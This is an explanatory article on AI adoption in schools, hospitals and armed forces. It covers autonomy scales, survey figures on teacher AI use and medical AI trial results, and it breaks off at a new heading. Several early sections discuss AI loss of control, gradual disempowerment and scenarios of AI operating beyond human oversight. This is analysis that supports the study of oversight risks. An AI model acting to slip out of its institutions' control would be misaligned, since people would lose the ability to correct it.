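# AI and automation in schools, hospitals and the military: present uses and the long-run risks of rapid adoption

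## What is being adopted, and the argument that early gains hide later harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human perception, judgement or language, such as reading a scan, marking an essay or picking out a vehicle in a photograph. Schools, hospitals and armed forces have had some of these systems for decades, but adoption sped up after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in their daily lives for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

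Adoption means an institution's regular use of a system in its real work; a trial or a purchase does not count. Delegation means handing all or part of a task or decision from a person to a machine. Institutions mostly adopt systems for gains that appear within weeks or months, such as hours saved or cases cleared. The worry is that some of the harms would take years to appear, and that by then the institution could no longer easily change course.

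### Four kinds of system

The systems being adopted fall into four kinds, which fail in different ways. In fixed-rule automation, programmers write every rule in advance, so an engineer can usually trace a mistake to the line of code that caused it. A predictive model scores a new case using statistical patterns in past ones, and it does badly when new cases stop resembling the old. Generative AI produces text, images or code on request, and its typical fault is a false statement that reads fluently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the fourth kind, an agent, as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. An agent may act in a records database or, through a drone or a robot, in the physical world, and its mistakes may take effect before anyone reads about them.

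Each kind has ordinary uses in all three institutions:

| | School | Hospital | Military headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule automation | Timetable software that never puts two classes in one room | Pharmacy software that blocks a dose above a set limit | An alarm that sounds when an aircraft enters a marked zone |
| Predictive model | A score for each pupil's risk of dropping out | A score for each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection | An estimate of which shapes in a drone image are tanks |
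| Generative AI | A draft lesson plan | A draft note from a recorded consultation | A summary of the day's intelligence reports |
| Agent | Software that marks homework, enters the grades and writes to parents | Software that reads a referral, books the scan and orders the blood tests | Software that finds a gap in surveillance and sends a drone to fill it |

In practice, a product meant for drafting can become a decision-support system (software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides) without anyone having chosen that. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Major General William Taylor, a US Army commander. It emerged in 2025 that he had consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions that affected thousands of soldiers.

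### Degrees of human control

How much control a person keeps is a separate matter from the kind of system, and from how capable it is. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, and they can let a feeble one run unattended on a simple job. Engineers have graded such arrangements since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remote-controlled work under the sea, a lineage that the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces. Feng and colleagues use five levels, and name each after the role left to the user. Suppose that a hospital has software to manage antibiotics for patients with infections:

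1. Operator: the doctor plans the treatment, and the software helps on request, for instance by looking up a dose.
2. Collaborator: doctor and software share the planning and the work, and the doctor can take over any part at any time.
3. Consultant: the software leads and asks the doctor for knowledge and preferences. The doctor can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
4. Approver: the software orders the drugs, and turns to the doctor only when it meets an obstacle or when an order falls into a class that the hospital has marked as risky.
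5. Observer: the software makes every decision and the doctor watches.

Debates about weapons mostly use coarser categories. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can stop it, and a person out of the loop has neither role. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action, so its operator is on the loop at best.

All these terms describe a person's formal position, not what the person can do from it. A doctor who confirms two hundred alerts in a shift, at a second or two each, is formally in the loop but in practice is close to an observer. The stricter idea of meaningful human control therefore requires a person with enough time, information, understanding and authority to change the outcome. Chin and colleagues give an example from marketing. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a promotion, with a slogan from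 a generative AI tool, that much of the public took as mockery of the victims of a 1980 massacre. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and staff reportedly added the offending slogan later without sending it up for approval.

Risks also arise at low levels of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, lists over-reliance as a risk at level 1.

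### Two senses of "loss of control"

People use "loss of control" to mean either an institutional problem, in which a school, hospital or army cannot correct its own system in time, or a societal one, in which people in general lose influence over their institutions.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, another of the cases in Chin and colleagues, is a clear example of institutional loss of control. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag "high-risk" applicants for welfare funds. The system discriminated against certain groups, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The authorities owned the software and could have switched it off at any time.

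The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the phrase "loss of control" for something far more severe, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The *Report* concluded that current systems lacked the abilities for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that judgement, although it may be out of date because the field moves quickly and the *Report* reviewed only evidence from before December 2025. The argument about schools and hospitals does not depend on that judgement, because an institution can lose control of a scoring model that has no ability to resist anyone.

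*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of societal loss of control. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is easy to overlook because it has always been present: institutions need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people fed, trained and more or less willing. If machines replace that labour, institutions lose this need, and people's votes, strikes and purchases also lose influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one funded by taxes on their wages. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence in this way, through many small delegations and without a sudden takeover.

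The two losses can occur separately. An education ministry might have complete control of its exam-marking software while parents and teachers have lost every means of contesting a mark. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist on asking who has it and at what level. A government's control may grow at its citizens' expense. People also routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the objectives and the rules, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and disempowerment is permanent only if no realistic means of restoring influence remains. A long list of delegated tasks is therefore weak evidence of permanent disempowerment unless one also knows who can take those tasks back.

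### The argument in six premises

The case that early gains hide later harm runs as follows.

1. Adoption brings real early gains, and these drive further adoption.
2. Oversight weakens as reliance grows, partly through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.
3. The skills that people need to oversee the system, or to take over from it, decay or never form.
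4. Linked systems fail in ways that nobody foresees, and under tight coupling (links so direct that a fault spreads before anyone can step in) nobody can stop the failure.
5. Dependence is hard to reverse, and may end in lock-in, where leaving a technology costs so much that users stay even when it no longer serves them.
6. Competition keeps single institutions from holding back.

Therefore rapid adoption risks lasting harm which early evaluations do not show.

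*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a similar chain. In its scenario, AI systems first write emails and handle administration, then run projects and departments, then whole supply chains. People lose the skills they would need to reassert command. Switching the systems off becomes ruinously expensive, and a military that gave them up would face defeat by one that had not. People hand over authority through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. The paper offers no measurements for this scenario. It also calls AI-enabled weapons and the careful integration of AI into command increasingly essential to military strength, and does not conclude that armies should abstain from using AI.

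Weak oversight, lost skill and linked failure can each cause some harm without the other two. In this argument, the harm lasts because dependence is hard to reverse, and competition may lead an institution to go ahead even when it sees the danger. Some of these premises can be false without defeating the whole argument. If dependence turns out to be easy to undo, for example, the other premises still support a warning about temporary damage.

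The payments company Klarna suffered this kind of damage. Chin and colleagues report that it sharply slowed hiring and gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company started recruiting people again. It could do so because plenty of people who could do the job were still available. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists could not rebuild its staff as quickly, because a new specialist takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues add that training can be neglected even before AI does a task well, because employers and students have little reason to invest in skills they expect to be automated.

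### Why an early evaluation can miss the harm

A hospital might test an AI assistant for reading scans in a twelve-week trial that measures how fast radiologists work and how many tumours they miss. Even if they worked faster and missed fewer tumours, at least three harms would go undetected, however carefully the hospital ran the trial.

One harm begins in the third year, when the first trainees who learned with the assistant start working without a senior colleague beside them. Another affects people outside the trial, such as patients at a second hospital where those trainees later work. A third may appear only when the system becomes unavailable, for example during a network failure, because until then the assistant makes up for what its users can no longer do.

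There is experimental evidence that taking away an AI assistant can harm performance. Chin and colleagues report three randomised trials, by Liu and others, in which participants worked on fraction problems or reading-comprehension passages with an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning. In the fraction task, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for those who had never had one, and they gave up on more problems. Some of the gap may reflect surprise or lost momentum rather than lost ability, and the results may not apply to hospital work. Still, a short trial can detect this kind of harm, but only if it includes a session without the assistant.

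Short trials can also miss rare failures. If a serious breakdown happens at random in a hospital about once every two years, there is roughly an 89% chance that none will happen during a twelve-week trial there.

Few people have a strong reason to look for delayed harm. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It finds little long-term research on how sustained use of AI affects people's ability to judge and decide, and notes that pressure to deploy quickly reduces the time for evaluation. This explains why evidence of harm might be missing, but it does not show that the harm exists. Anyone who claims that a harm is hidden can always explain away a failure to find it. The claim is therefore useful only insofar as it tells investigators where to look, for example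 by following users for years, counting people outside the trial, and occasionally switching the system off to see what happens.

### The case against waiting

The opposing thesis is that delay also leads to deaths and lost learning, and that institutions have absorbed earlier technologies without disaster. Suppose a tool prevents one death in every thousand admissions, and a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year waits three years to see whether late harms appear. The delay would lead to 60 avoidable deaths. Similarly, a pupil who goes without a good tutor for three years cannot get those years back. These losses are as hard to see as the late harms, because no one can identify the patients a tool would have saved. Precaution can also go wrong in other ways, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures.

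The historical half of the thesis has considerable support. Few people can now make fire by rubbing sticks together, but Chin and colleagues remark that matches have made everybody better at lighting fires. Calculators replaced long multiplication by hand without harming mathematics. The *Report* notes that past waves of automation eventually led to strong gains in real wages for many workers, though only after significant hardship for displaced workers. On this view, losing a skill is harmful only if someone will still need it.

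There are two strong replies to the calculator comparison. First, schools absorbed the calculator partly because they made a deliberate rule of teaching arithmetic first. Second, earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move up to more complex ones, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, including judging when to trust a calculation. Whether they are right is still an open question, and it matters more for software that a hospital would rely on to check other software than for a chatbot that drafts lesson plans.

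Much of the disagreement is about whether adoption can be reversed. If a hospital can switch a system off and still treat its patients properly the next day, early adoption with close monitoring is better than waiting, because patients benefit in the meantime and the monitoring produces evidence that a twelve-week trial could not. If the hospital can no longer treat patients properly without the system, monitoring may reveal a harm that the hospital has no practical way to end.

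## AI in schools: uses, spread and measured gains

Teachers could start using generative AI without waiting for their schools to buy anything. Joseph South of the education non-profit ISTE told the American schools newspaper Education Week that new classroom technology usually spreads slowly because it needs equipment, whereas anyone can open a chatbot on a phone. Much of the AI use recorded in surveys is therefore by individual teachers on their own initiative. In a Gallup poll of early 2026, only 18% of teachers had any formal guidance from administrators on these tools, Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. By contrast, a school or district has to install the systems that monitor pupils.

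American survey organisations have asked teachers about AI every year since 2023. Their figures cover only the United States and are a poor guide to countries where a ministry chooses the tools.

### What the systems do, and who acts on the output

Lesson planning and preparation are the most common uses. The teacher types in a topic and an age group, and the chatbot returns a plan, worksheet or quiz, which the teacher can correct before pupils see it. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 teachers, found that 69% of those who had used AI for work had made quizzes, study guides or other materials with it, and 52% had planned lessons. The amount of checking the output needs varies a good deal. In NPR's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, says that AI cut the time she spends writing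 multiple-choice questions from an hour or more to five minutes. But Joann Purcell, who teaches mathematics near Chicago, had to look for so many mistakes in AI-written problems that she might as well have written them herself.

Pupils act directly on the output of a tutoring program. The program sets a problem, reads the answer and gives a hint, and an adult does not have to see the exchange. Some tutoring programs also advise teachers. Khanmigo, made by the non-profit Khan Academy, recommends how to group pupils for small-group work. *The Future of Math Class* (Prothero, 2025) describes a primary teacher in Newark, New Jersey, who has come to rely on it.

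Marking software proposes a score or drafts comments, and the teacher either checks them or passes them on unchecked. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties non-profit, found that only 17% of teachers had received guidance on monitoring AI systems, for instance by reviewing the grades a system assigns.

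Teachers also use AI to translate texts and to rewrite them at a simpler reading level, so that weaker readers can follow the same lesson. Simplifying texts is very common, a RAND researcher says in *Teachers and Principals Are Turning to AI. Here's How* (Banerji, 2025). Disabled pupils sometimes use the tools directly. A special-education teacher in Florida told NPR that an autistic pupil had used AI to complete an assignment he could not have managed alone. Perhaps more often, adults use AI to write about these pupils. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 57% of licensed special-education teachers used it to help with the formal plans that set out a disabled pupil's teaching and adjustments. Schools review the main type of plan once a year, so an error that the teacher misses could affect a pupil for months.

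Schools use other systems to look for cheating. AI-text detectors estimate whether a chatbot wrote a piece of text, and the teacher decides whether to confront the pupil. More than half of the teachers in the Ipsos poll had used one. Of these, 13% relied on it a lot to judge whether work was a pupil's own, 38% a little, and 48% not at all. Exam-proctoring software monitors a pupil through a webcam during a remote test and flags suspicious behaviour, such as repeated glances away from the screen, for staff to review.

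Account monitoring is far more widespread. The software tracks logins, searches, emails or the contents of a pupil's screen, and staff, and sometimes the police, act on what it finds. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 89% of teachers but only 50% of parents said that their school did this. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 29% said that it covered pupils' personal devices and 39% that it ran outside school hours.

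Weapon detection systems scan people as they enter, and a guard or teacher decides whether to stop someone. About 36% of teachers said their school had such a system. This figure and the one for account monitoring may include systems that don't use AI, because the survey questions covered any technology used for these purposes.

A teacher can throw away a bad worksheet without affecting anyone else, but a pupil may be wrongly accused when a detector or monitoring program makes a mistake.

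### How far use has spread

The longest series comes from the EdWeek Research Center, the survey arm of Education Week. In 2023, 34% of teachers said they used AI tools in the classroom "a little", "some" or "a lot". The share was 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). Between those two years, training grew, and companies such as Google and Microsoft built generative AI into products that schools already used. Education Week reports a share of 62% between August and October 2026.

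This looks like a plateau, but the samples are small: 264 teachers in 2025 (Vilcarino, 2026, *Students Are Experiencing AI in Very Different Ways. Is That a Problem?*) and 590 in 2026. The true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 8. If growth has stalled, one possible reason is that most willing teachers may already have started using AI, since 21% of teachers in 2025 had never used it and did not plan to. Experts consulted by Education Week also point to limited guidance and to a backlash against screens, which led Los Angeles and New York City to hold back pupils' use of AI in September 2026.

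RAND, a research organisation, found a steep rise over the same period, with AI use for mathematics teaching going from 45% in 2025 to 74% in 2026, according to Education Week. Both results could be right if mathematics teachers were catching up with their colleagues. *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a Gallup survey of 2,232 teachers, gives some support for this. It found that 59% of mathematics teachers had used AI for work that school year, compared with 71% of English teachers. RAND's respondents may also have counted uses of AI that Education Week's did not.

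Laird and colleagues report the highest national figure, with 85% of teachers using AI in the 2024–25 school year. At the low end, RAND found in autumn 2023 that 18% of teachers used AI regularly and another 15% had tried it (reported in Education Week, 2024). Differences in question wording explain much of the gap.

| Source | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
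| RAND, in Education Week | Autumn 2023 | Teachers | Regular use in teaching | 18% |
| Gallup | March–April 2025 | Public-school teachers | Any AI tool for work or teaching that school year | 60% |
| Gallup | March–April 2025 | Public-school teachers | Use at least weekly | 32% |
| EdWeek, in Vilcarino | June–July 2025 | Teachers | AI tools in the classroom, even "a little" | 61% |
| Laird and colleagues | June–August 2025 | Teachers of grades 6–12 (ages 11 to 18) | At least one item on a list of class uses | 85% |
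| Ipsos | April–May 2026 | Teachers | AI for any work task, at any time | 62% |
| Ipsos | April–May 2026 | Teachers | AI during lessons on at least one day in an average week | 23% |
| EdWeek, in Education Week | August–October 2026 | Teachers | AI tools in the classroom, even "a little" | 62% |

Ipsos asked whether teachers had used AI "to help with any of your work or tasks as a teacher", so a teacher who tried a chatbot once in 2024 and then stopped could truthfully answer yes. Gallup asked about one school year, but its definition of AI included "chatbots, adaptive learning systems, or other interactive AI platforms". American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) found that 94% of educators in one school district used AI "in some capacity" and 56% used it regularly.

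Laird and colleagues used a different method to get the 85% figure, showing teachers a list of possible uses, including adaptive tests and remote proctoring, and counting anyone who ticked at least one. A list reminds people of software they might not otherwise think of as AI, and 24% of teachers said AI had simply appeared in a tool they already had. The answers about grading suggest how large this effect may be. According to Vilcarino and Langreo (2025) in *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students*, 45% of teachers reported the use of AI grading tools on the CDT list. In the Ipsos poll, only 15% of teachers who used AI had used it to grade or write feedback, which is about 9% of all teachers.

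CDT also left out teachers of younger children, who use AI less. That explains only part of the gap, since Gallup found that 66% to 67% of middle- and high-school teachers used AI, compared with 60% of all teachers.

The headline figures are too high if adoption means regular use in real work. The Ipsos survey suggests that in an average week about half of American teachers use AI at least once for planning or administration, and about a quarter use it during lessons.

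Pupils use AI more at home than in class. In the same poll, 56% of teachers said their pupils did not use it in the classroom on any day of an average week. RAND found that the share of teenagers using AI for homework rose from 40% in May 2025 to 49% in May 2026, according to EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead*. The share was 57% in families earning $150,000 or more and 43% in families earning under $50,000. A year earlier, RAND had found no statistically significant gap between the two groups.

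### Hours saved

The best-known estimate of how much time AI saves teachers comes from Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation. Teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, or about six working weeks over a school year. Ipsos found much smaller savings a year later. Of the teachers who had used AI, 14% said it saved them no time, 29% less than an hour a week, and 34% one or two hours. Only 8% reported saving more than five hours.

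Most of the difference between the Gallup and Ipsos averages disappears when both cover the same people. Gallup's 5.9 hours applies to the 32% of teachers who used AI weekly. Across all teachers, the saving was 1.7 hours a week in schools without an AI policy and 2.3 hours in schools with one. Using the midpoint of each Ipsos band, except for the top band, where six hours is assumed, gives an average of about 1.7 hours among users and about one hour across all teachers.

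The remaining difference may come from how the pollsters asked. Gallup asked for the hours saved on each of six tasks, such as making worksheets and marking, subtracted the time lost on any task that AI slowed down, trimmed extreme answers and added up the rest. Ipsos asked for one overall figure. If people tend to round up, Gallup's method would produce a larger total because they would do so six times.

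Neither organisation timed teachers or compared AI users with similar teachers who didn't use it. Frequent users are also likely to be the people who found the tools useful. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 71% of teachers said that pupils' use of AI had given them the extra work of checking whether a pupil's work was the pupil's own. A reasonable estimate is that the average teacher believes AI saves an hour or two a week. The net saving could be smaller, and none of these surveys measured it.

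In an Ipsos survey, 16% of teachers who use AI said it had improved the quality of their materials a lot, and 56% said a little. Among all respondents, 32% agreed that AI was making them better teachers and 52% disagreed.

### Whether pupils learn more

Many teachers who find AI useful for their own work doubt that it helps their pupils. The Ipsos poll asked how well statements about AI described respondents' views. Only 3% answered "very" or "extremely well" for the statement that AI helps pupils who are behind to catch up, while 54% did for the statement that AI makes critical thinking harder to learn. In the CDT survey, however, 59% of teachers agreed that AI lets pupils have more personalised lessons, according to Vilcarino and Langreo.

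AI could plausibly help or hinder learning. A tutoring program can respond to thirty pupils at once, which a teacher cannot do. But Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology, told Vilcarino and Langreo that developers originally built these systems to get tasks done quickly, whereas learning is slow and takes effort. A chatbot may complete a pupil's exercise well without teaching the pupil anything.

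Randomised trials are better evidence than surveys of opinion, which cannot settle whether AI helps pupils learn because no teacher sees how the same class would have done without it. In these trials, researchers give a tutoring program to randomly chosen pupils or classes and compare their results with those of the rest. A good result is much better evidence of learning if the pupils took the final test without the program, as in the fraction experiments by Liu and others.

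The comparison group also matters. If one group stays after school for an hour of AI tutoring while the other goes home, a higher score in the first group might come from the software or from the extra hour. To tell which, the trial would need a third group that spent the hour with a teacher or a textbook. It would also need to run longer, or at least test the pupils again the following year, because a gain after six weeks may be partly due to novelty and may fade.

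Software that advises human tutors needs its own trials. Pupils never use it themselves, so they are less likely to depend on it, but their tutors might come to do so.

### Harms already visible

Schools can harm pupils immediately by falsely accusing them of cheating. RAND's *Supporting Responsible AI Use in Schools* lists false accusations among the concerns of teachers, pupils and families. It is hard to establish how common they are, because often neither the accused pupil nor the school can prove who wrote an essay. Laird and colleagues asked teachers about several consequences for pupils, including wrong or unprovable accusations, and found no significant increase.

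AI detectors need care because even a low rate of false flags can lead to many wrong accusations. Suppose that a school's pupils hand in 20,000 essays a year and that a chatbot wrote 2,000 of them. A detector that catches 80% of the chatbot's essays and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will raise 1,600 correct flags and 180 false ones. If teachers acted on every flag, about one accusation in ten would be against an honest pupil. If the chatbot had written only 200 of the essays, the same detector would raise 160 correct flags and 198 false ones. Teachers therefore cannot judge from a flag alone how likely it is to be correct.

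The evidence linking AI use to data breaches in schools is suggestive but weak. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 23% of teachers said that their school had suffered a large-scale breach of pupil data during 2024–25. The figure was 28% among teachers who used AI in many ways and 18% among those who used it in few ways or none. The difference is probably not due to chance. But Laird and colleagues did not ask whether an AI product had caused the breach, and schools that use a lot of AI probably also use a lot of other software that can leak data. Teachers who follow technology closely may also be more likely to hear of a breach.

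The same caution applies to reports of systems going wrong. About 23% of teachers said that an AI system at their school had failed to work as described, treated pupils unfairly or damaged the community's trust. Heavy users reported this much more often than light users (38% against 10%), but they would report more problems even if every system were equally reliable, because they have more systems to watch.

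Half of the pupils in the survey agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. The share was 56% among pupils who reported many uses of AI in their classes and 46% among those who reported few or none, so classroom use alone is unlikely to explain the feeling. However, 55% of teachers agreed that AI left them more time to deal with pupils directly. Both groups could be right, if the extra time does not make up for lost trust. In the Ipsos poll, 59% of teachers thought that AI was eroding trust between pupils and teachers.

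Suspicion has already changed how teachers work. 39% of teachers told Ipsos that AI had led them to require more assignments by hand, 39% to require more in class, and 16% to set less homework. Naber, the biology teacher, told NPR that for years she had given extra credit to pupils who sent her a photograph from a beach clean-up, but stopped after her son showed her how easily AI could fake one.

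## AI in hospitals: uses, spread and measured gains

Doctors, like teachers, can use a chatbot without asking anyone. But they can usually use software that analyzes scans or estimates a patient's risk only after the hospital has bought it, and often only after a regulator has cleared it. Hospitals routinely record diagnoses, complications and deaths, so researchers can test medical AI more rigorously than AI for lesson planning. They have tested a few uses thoroughly, but most products reach the market without a trial in patients.

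### From taking notes to renewing prescriptions

Note-taking software, often called an ambient scribe, turns the audio of a consultation into a draft medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The software makes very few decisions, but its errors can still do harm, for example if the draft leaves out an allergy and the doctor signs it without noticing.

Image-reading software marks suspicious areas on a scan or gives the scan a risk score. Polyp-detection software analyzes live video during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The software draws a box around a possible growth, and the doctor decides whether to remove it. The doctor can check for a false alarm by looking at the boxed area, but gets no prompt when the software misses a growth.

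Warning systems calculate a patient's risk of deteriorating, for instance from sepsis, and alert staff when it passes a threshold. Diagnostic chatbots suggest what may be wrong with a patient and what to do next. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that checking their advice may take much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently. Hospitals use software to prepare insurance claims and insurers use it to review them, so the two sides can end up using AI against each other.

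A few systems act without a doctor checking each case. Some screen people with diabetes for eye damage, and pilot programs in Utah are moving towards software that renews prescriptions by itself. With most surgical robots, however, a surgeon steers the instruments from a console throughout the operation.

### How far use has spread

The share of American doctors who use AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (2025). By early 2026 it was 81%, the association reports in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. That figure comes from its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which 1,692 physicians reported their own AI use.

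The most common uses were summarising medical research and writing clinical documents, and the average number of uses per doctor rose from 1.1 to 2.3 between 2023 and 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. A doctor who uses a chatbot only to summarise journal articles counts as a user, so the 81% figure does not measure how often AI influences a diagnosis or treatment.

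The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised for sale. The September 2026 edition has 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier (The Medical Futurist, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). The FDA authorised ten of these devices in the decade after 1995 and 253 in 2024 alone (calculated in FDA Law Blog, *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*). Radiology accounted for 76% of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026).

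This count is a poor measure of adoption because it covers products rather than the hospitals that use them. It also leaves out a lot of software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, programs that advise professionals can fall outside the legal definition of a device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The Medical Futurist says that no authorised device uses generative AI, so the chatbots that doctors consult are not on the list.

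Authorisation also doesn't mean that a device has improved anyone's health. By July 2025, 96% of the listed devices had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, according to FDA Law Blog. This route requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new trial in patients. IntuitionLabs, a software company, cites an analysis of 691 cleared devices in which a randomised trial was reported for 1.6% and patients' outcomes for fewer than 1%.

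Outside the United States, signs of AI use come from other kinds of records. Sánchez reports that four busy endoscopy centres in Poland made AI polyp detection part of routine practice. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sánchez says that hospitals in Latin America usually import AI tools without local clinical evaluation. His search found no study from the region that compared doctors working with and without AI.

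### What the trials measured

A medical tool can improve patients' health, detect more disease, save time or make doctors' work more pleasant. Researchers can often measure detection and speed within months, but they may need years and many thousands of patients to find a difference in deaths. Most of the strong results Sánchez collects therefore concern detection and speed.

| Use | People in the study | Main result | Kind of gain |
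|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | 105,934 women | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI, 5.0 without | Detection |
| Polyp detection | 685 patients | Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without | Detection |
| Stroke alerts | 243 treated patients | Treatment to remove a clot began about 11 minutes sooner | Speed |
| Eye screening without a specialist | 900 people with diabetes | Software found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease | Accuracy, with no group screened in the usual way |
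| Written diagnostic cases | 50 doctors | Median score of 76% with the chatbot GPT-4, 74% without | No clear gain |

None of these studies could show whether patients lived longer or recovered better. The stroke result is promising because brain tissue dies quickly when a clot cuts off its blood supply, but the trial was too small to detect a difference in recovery. The eye-screening software missed about one case in eight. It still helps people who would otherwise not have seen a specialist, but it may leave patients worse off if it replaces an examination by a good one.

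#### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI breast-screening trial comes closest to measuring health. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women either to this standard reading or to a group in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

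The new arrangement could find more cancers and still be unsafe, because the software might flag more harmless tumours while a single reader misses dangerous ones. The researchers therefore chose as their main outcome interval cancers, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

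The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This narrowly met the researchers' preset standard for calling the AI arrangement "non-inferior", which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. But the interval also includes no change and a modest increase, so the trial did not establish the 12% cut that AusDoc's headline credits to AI.

Each group had about 53,000 women, so the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 33. Most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light at a later screening, after the two-year window or never. Early detection may greatly benefit a woman with a dangerous tumour, but a woman whose tumour would never have caused symptoms is treated unnecessarily. The trial did not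 measure how often such overdiagnosis happened, or how many women died of breast cancer.

The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were large or had spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48), although the researchers reported these differences only descriptively. Screening detected 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

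The clearest benefit was a 44% fall in radiologists' workload. If workload is counted in readings, each mammogram was read about 1.1 times on average instead of twice. A health service short of radiologists could use the time saved to read other scans or shorten waiting lists. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Theo Zanos of the American hospital group Northwell Health says that radiologists are scarcer than ever, a decade after a prediction that AI would soon displace them.

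Sweden tested one AI system in a programme where two readers already checked each mammogram. In a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the software could not save as many readings, and it might affect detection differently.

#### Polyps found and cancers prevented

Many more trials have tested polyp detection. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 20% in relative terms and cut the rate of missed adenomas by 55%. Most of the gain came from very small growths.

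It is less clear whether the software prevents cancer. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that each one-point rise in a doctor's adenoma detection rate goes with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. But this evidence comes from comparing doctors, and those who find more adenomas may also examine the bowel more carefully and find more of the dangerous ones. Software that mainly helps doctors find more tiny growths may not have the same effect.

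In two large trials, AI did not increase the number of advanced growths that doctors found during colonoscopy, Puig and Pellisé (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*. The patients in both trials had already had a positive stool test and were therefore more likely to have such growths. Doctors already found so many without AI that there may have been little room for improvement.

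Extra detection also has drawbacks. In the meta-analysis, doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless. Patients with small adenomas may need more follow-up colonoscopies, leaving fewer appointments for others. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weighed these drawbacks in 2025 and made only a weak recommendation in favour of the software. An observational study has also linked routine use of the software to doctors finding fewer adenomas when they work without it.

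### Relief from paperwork

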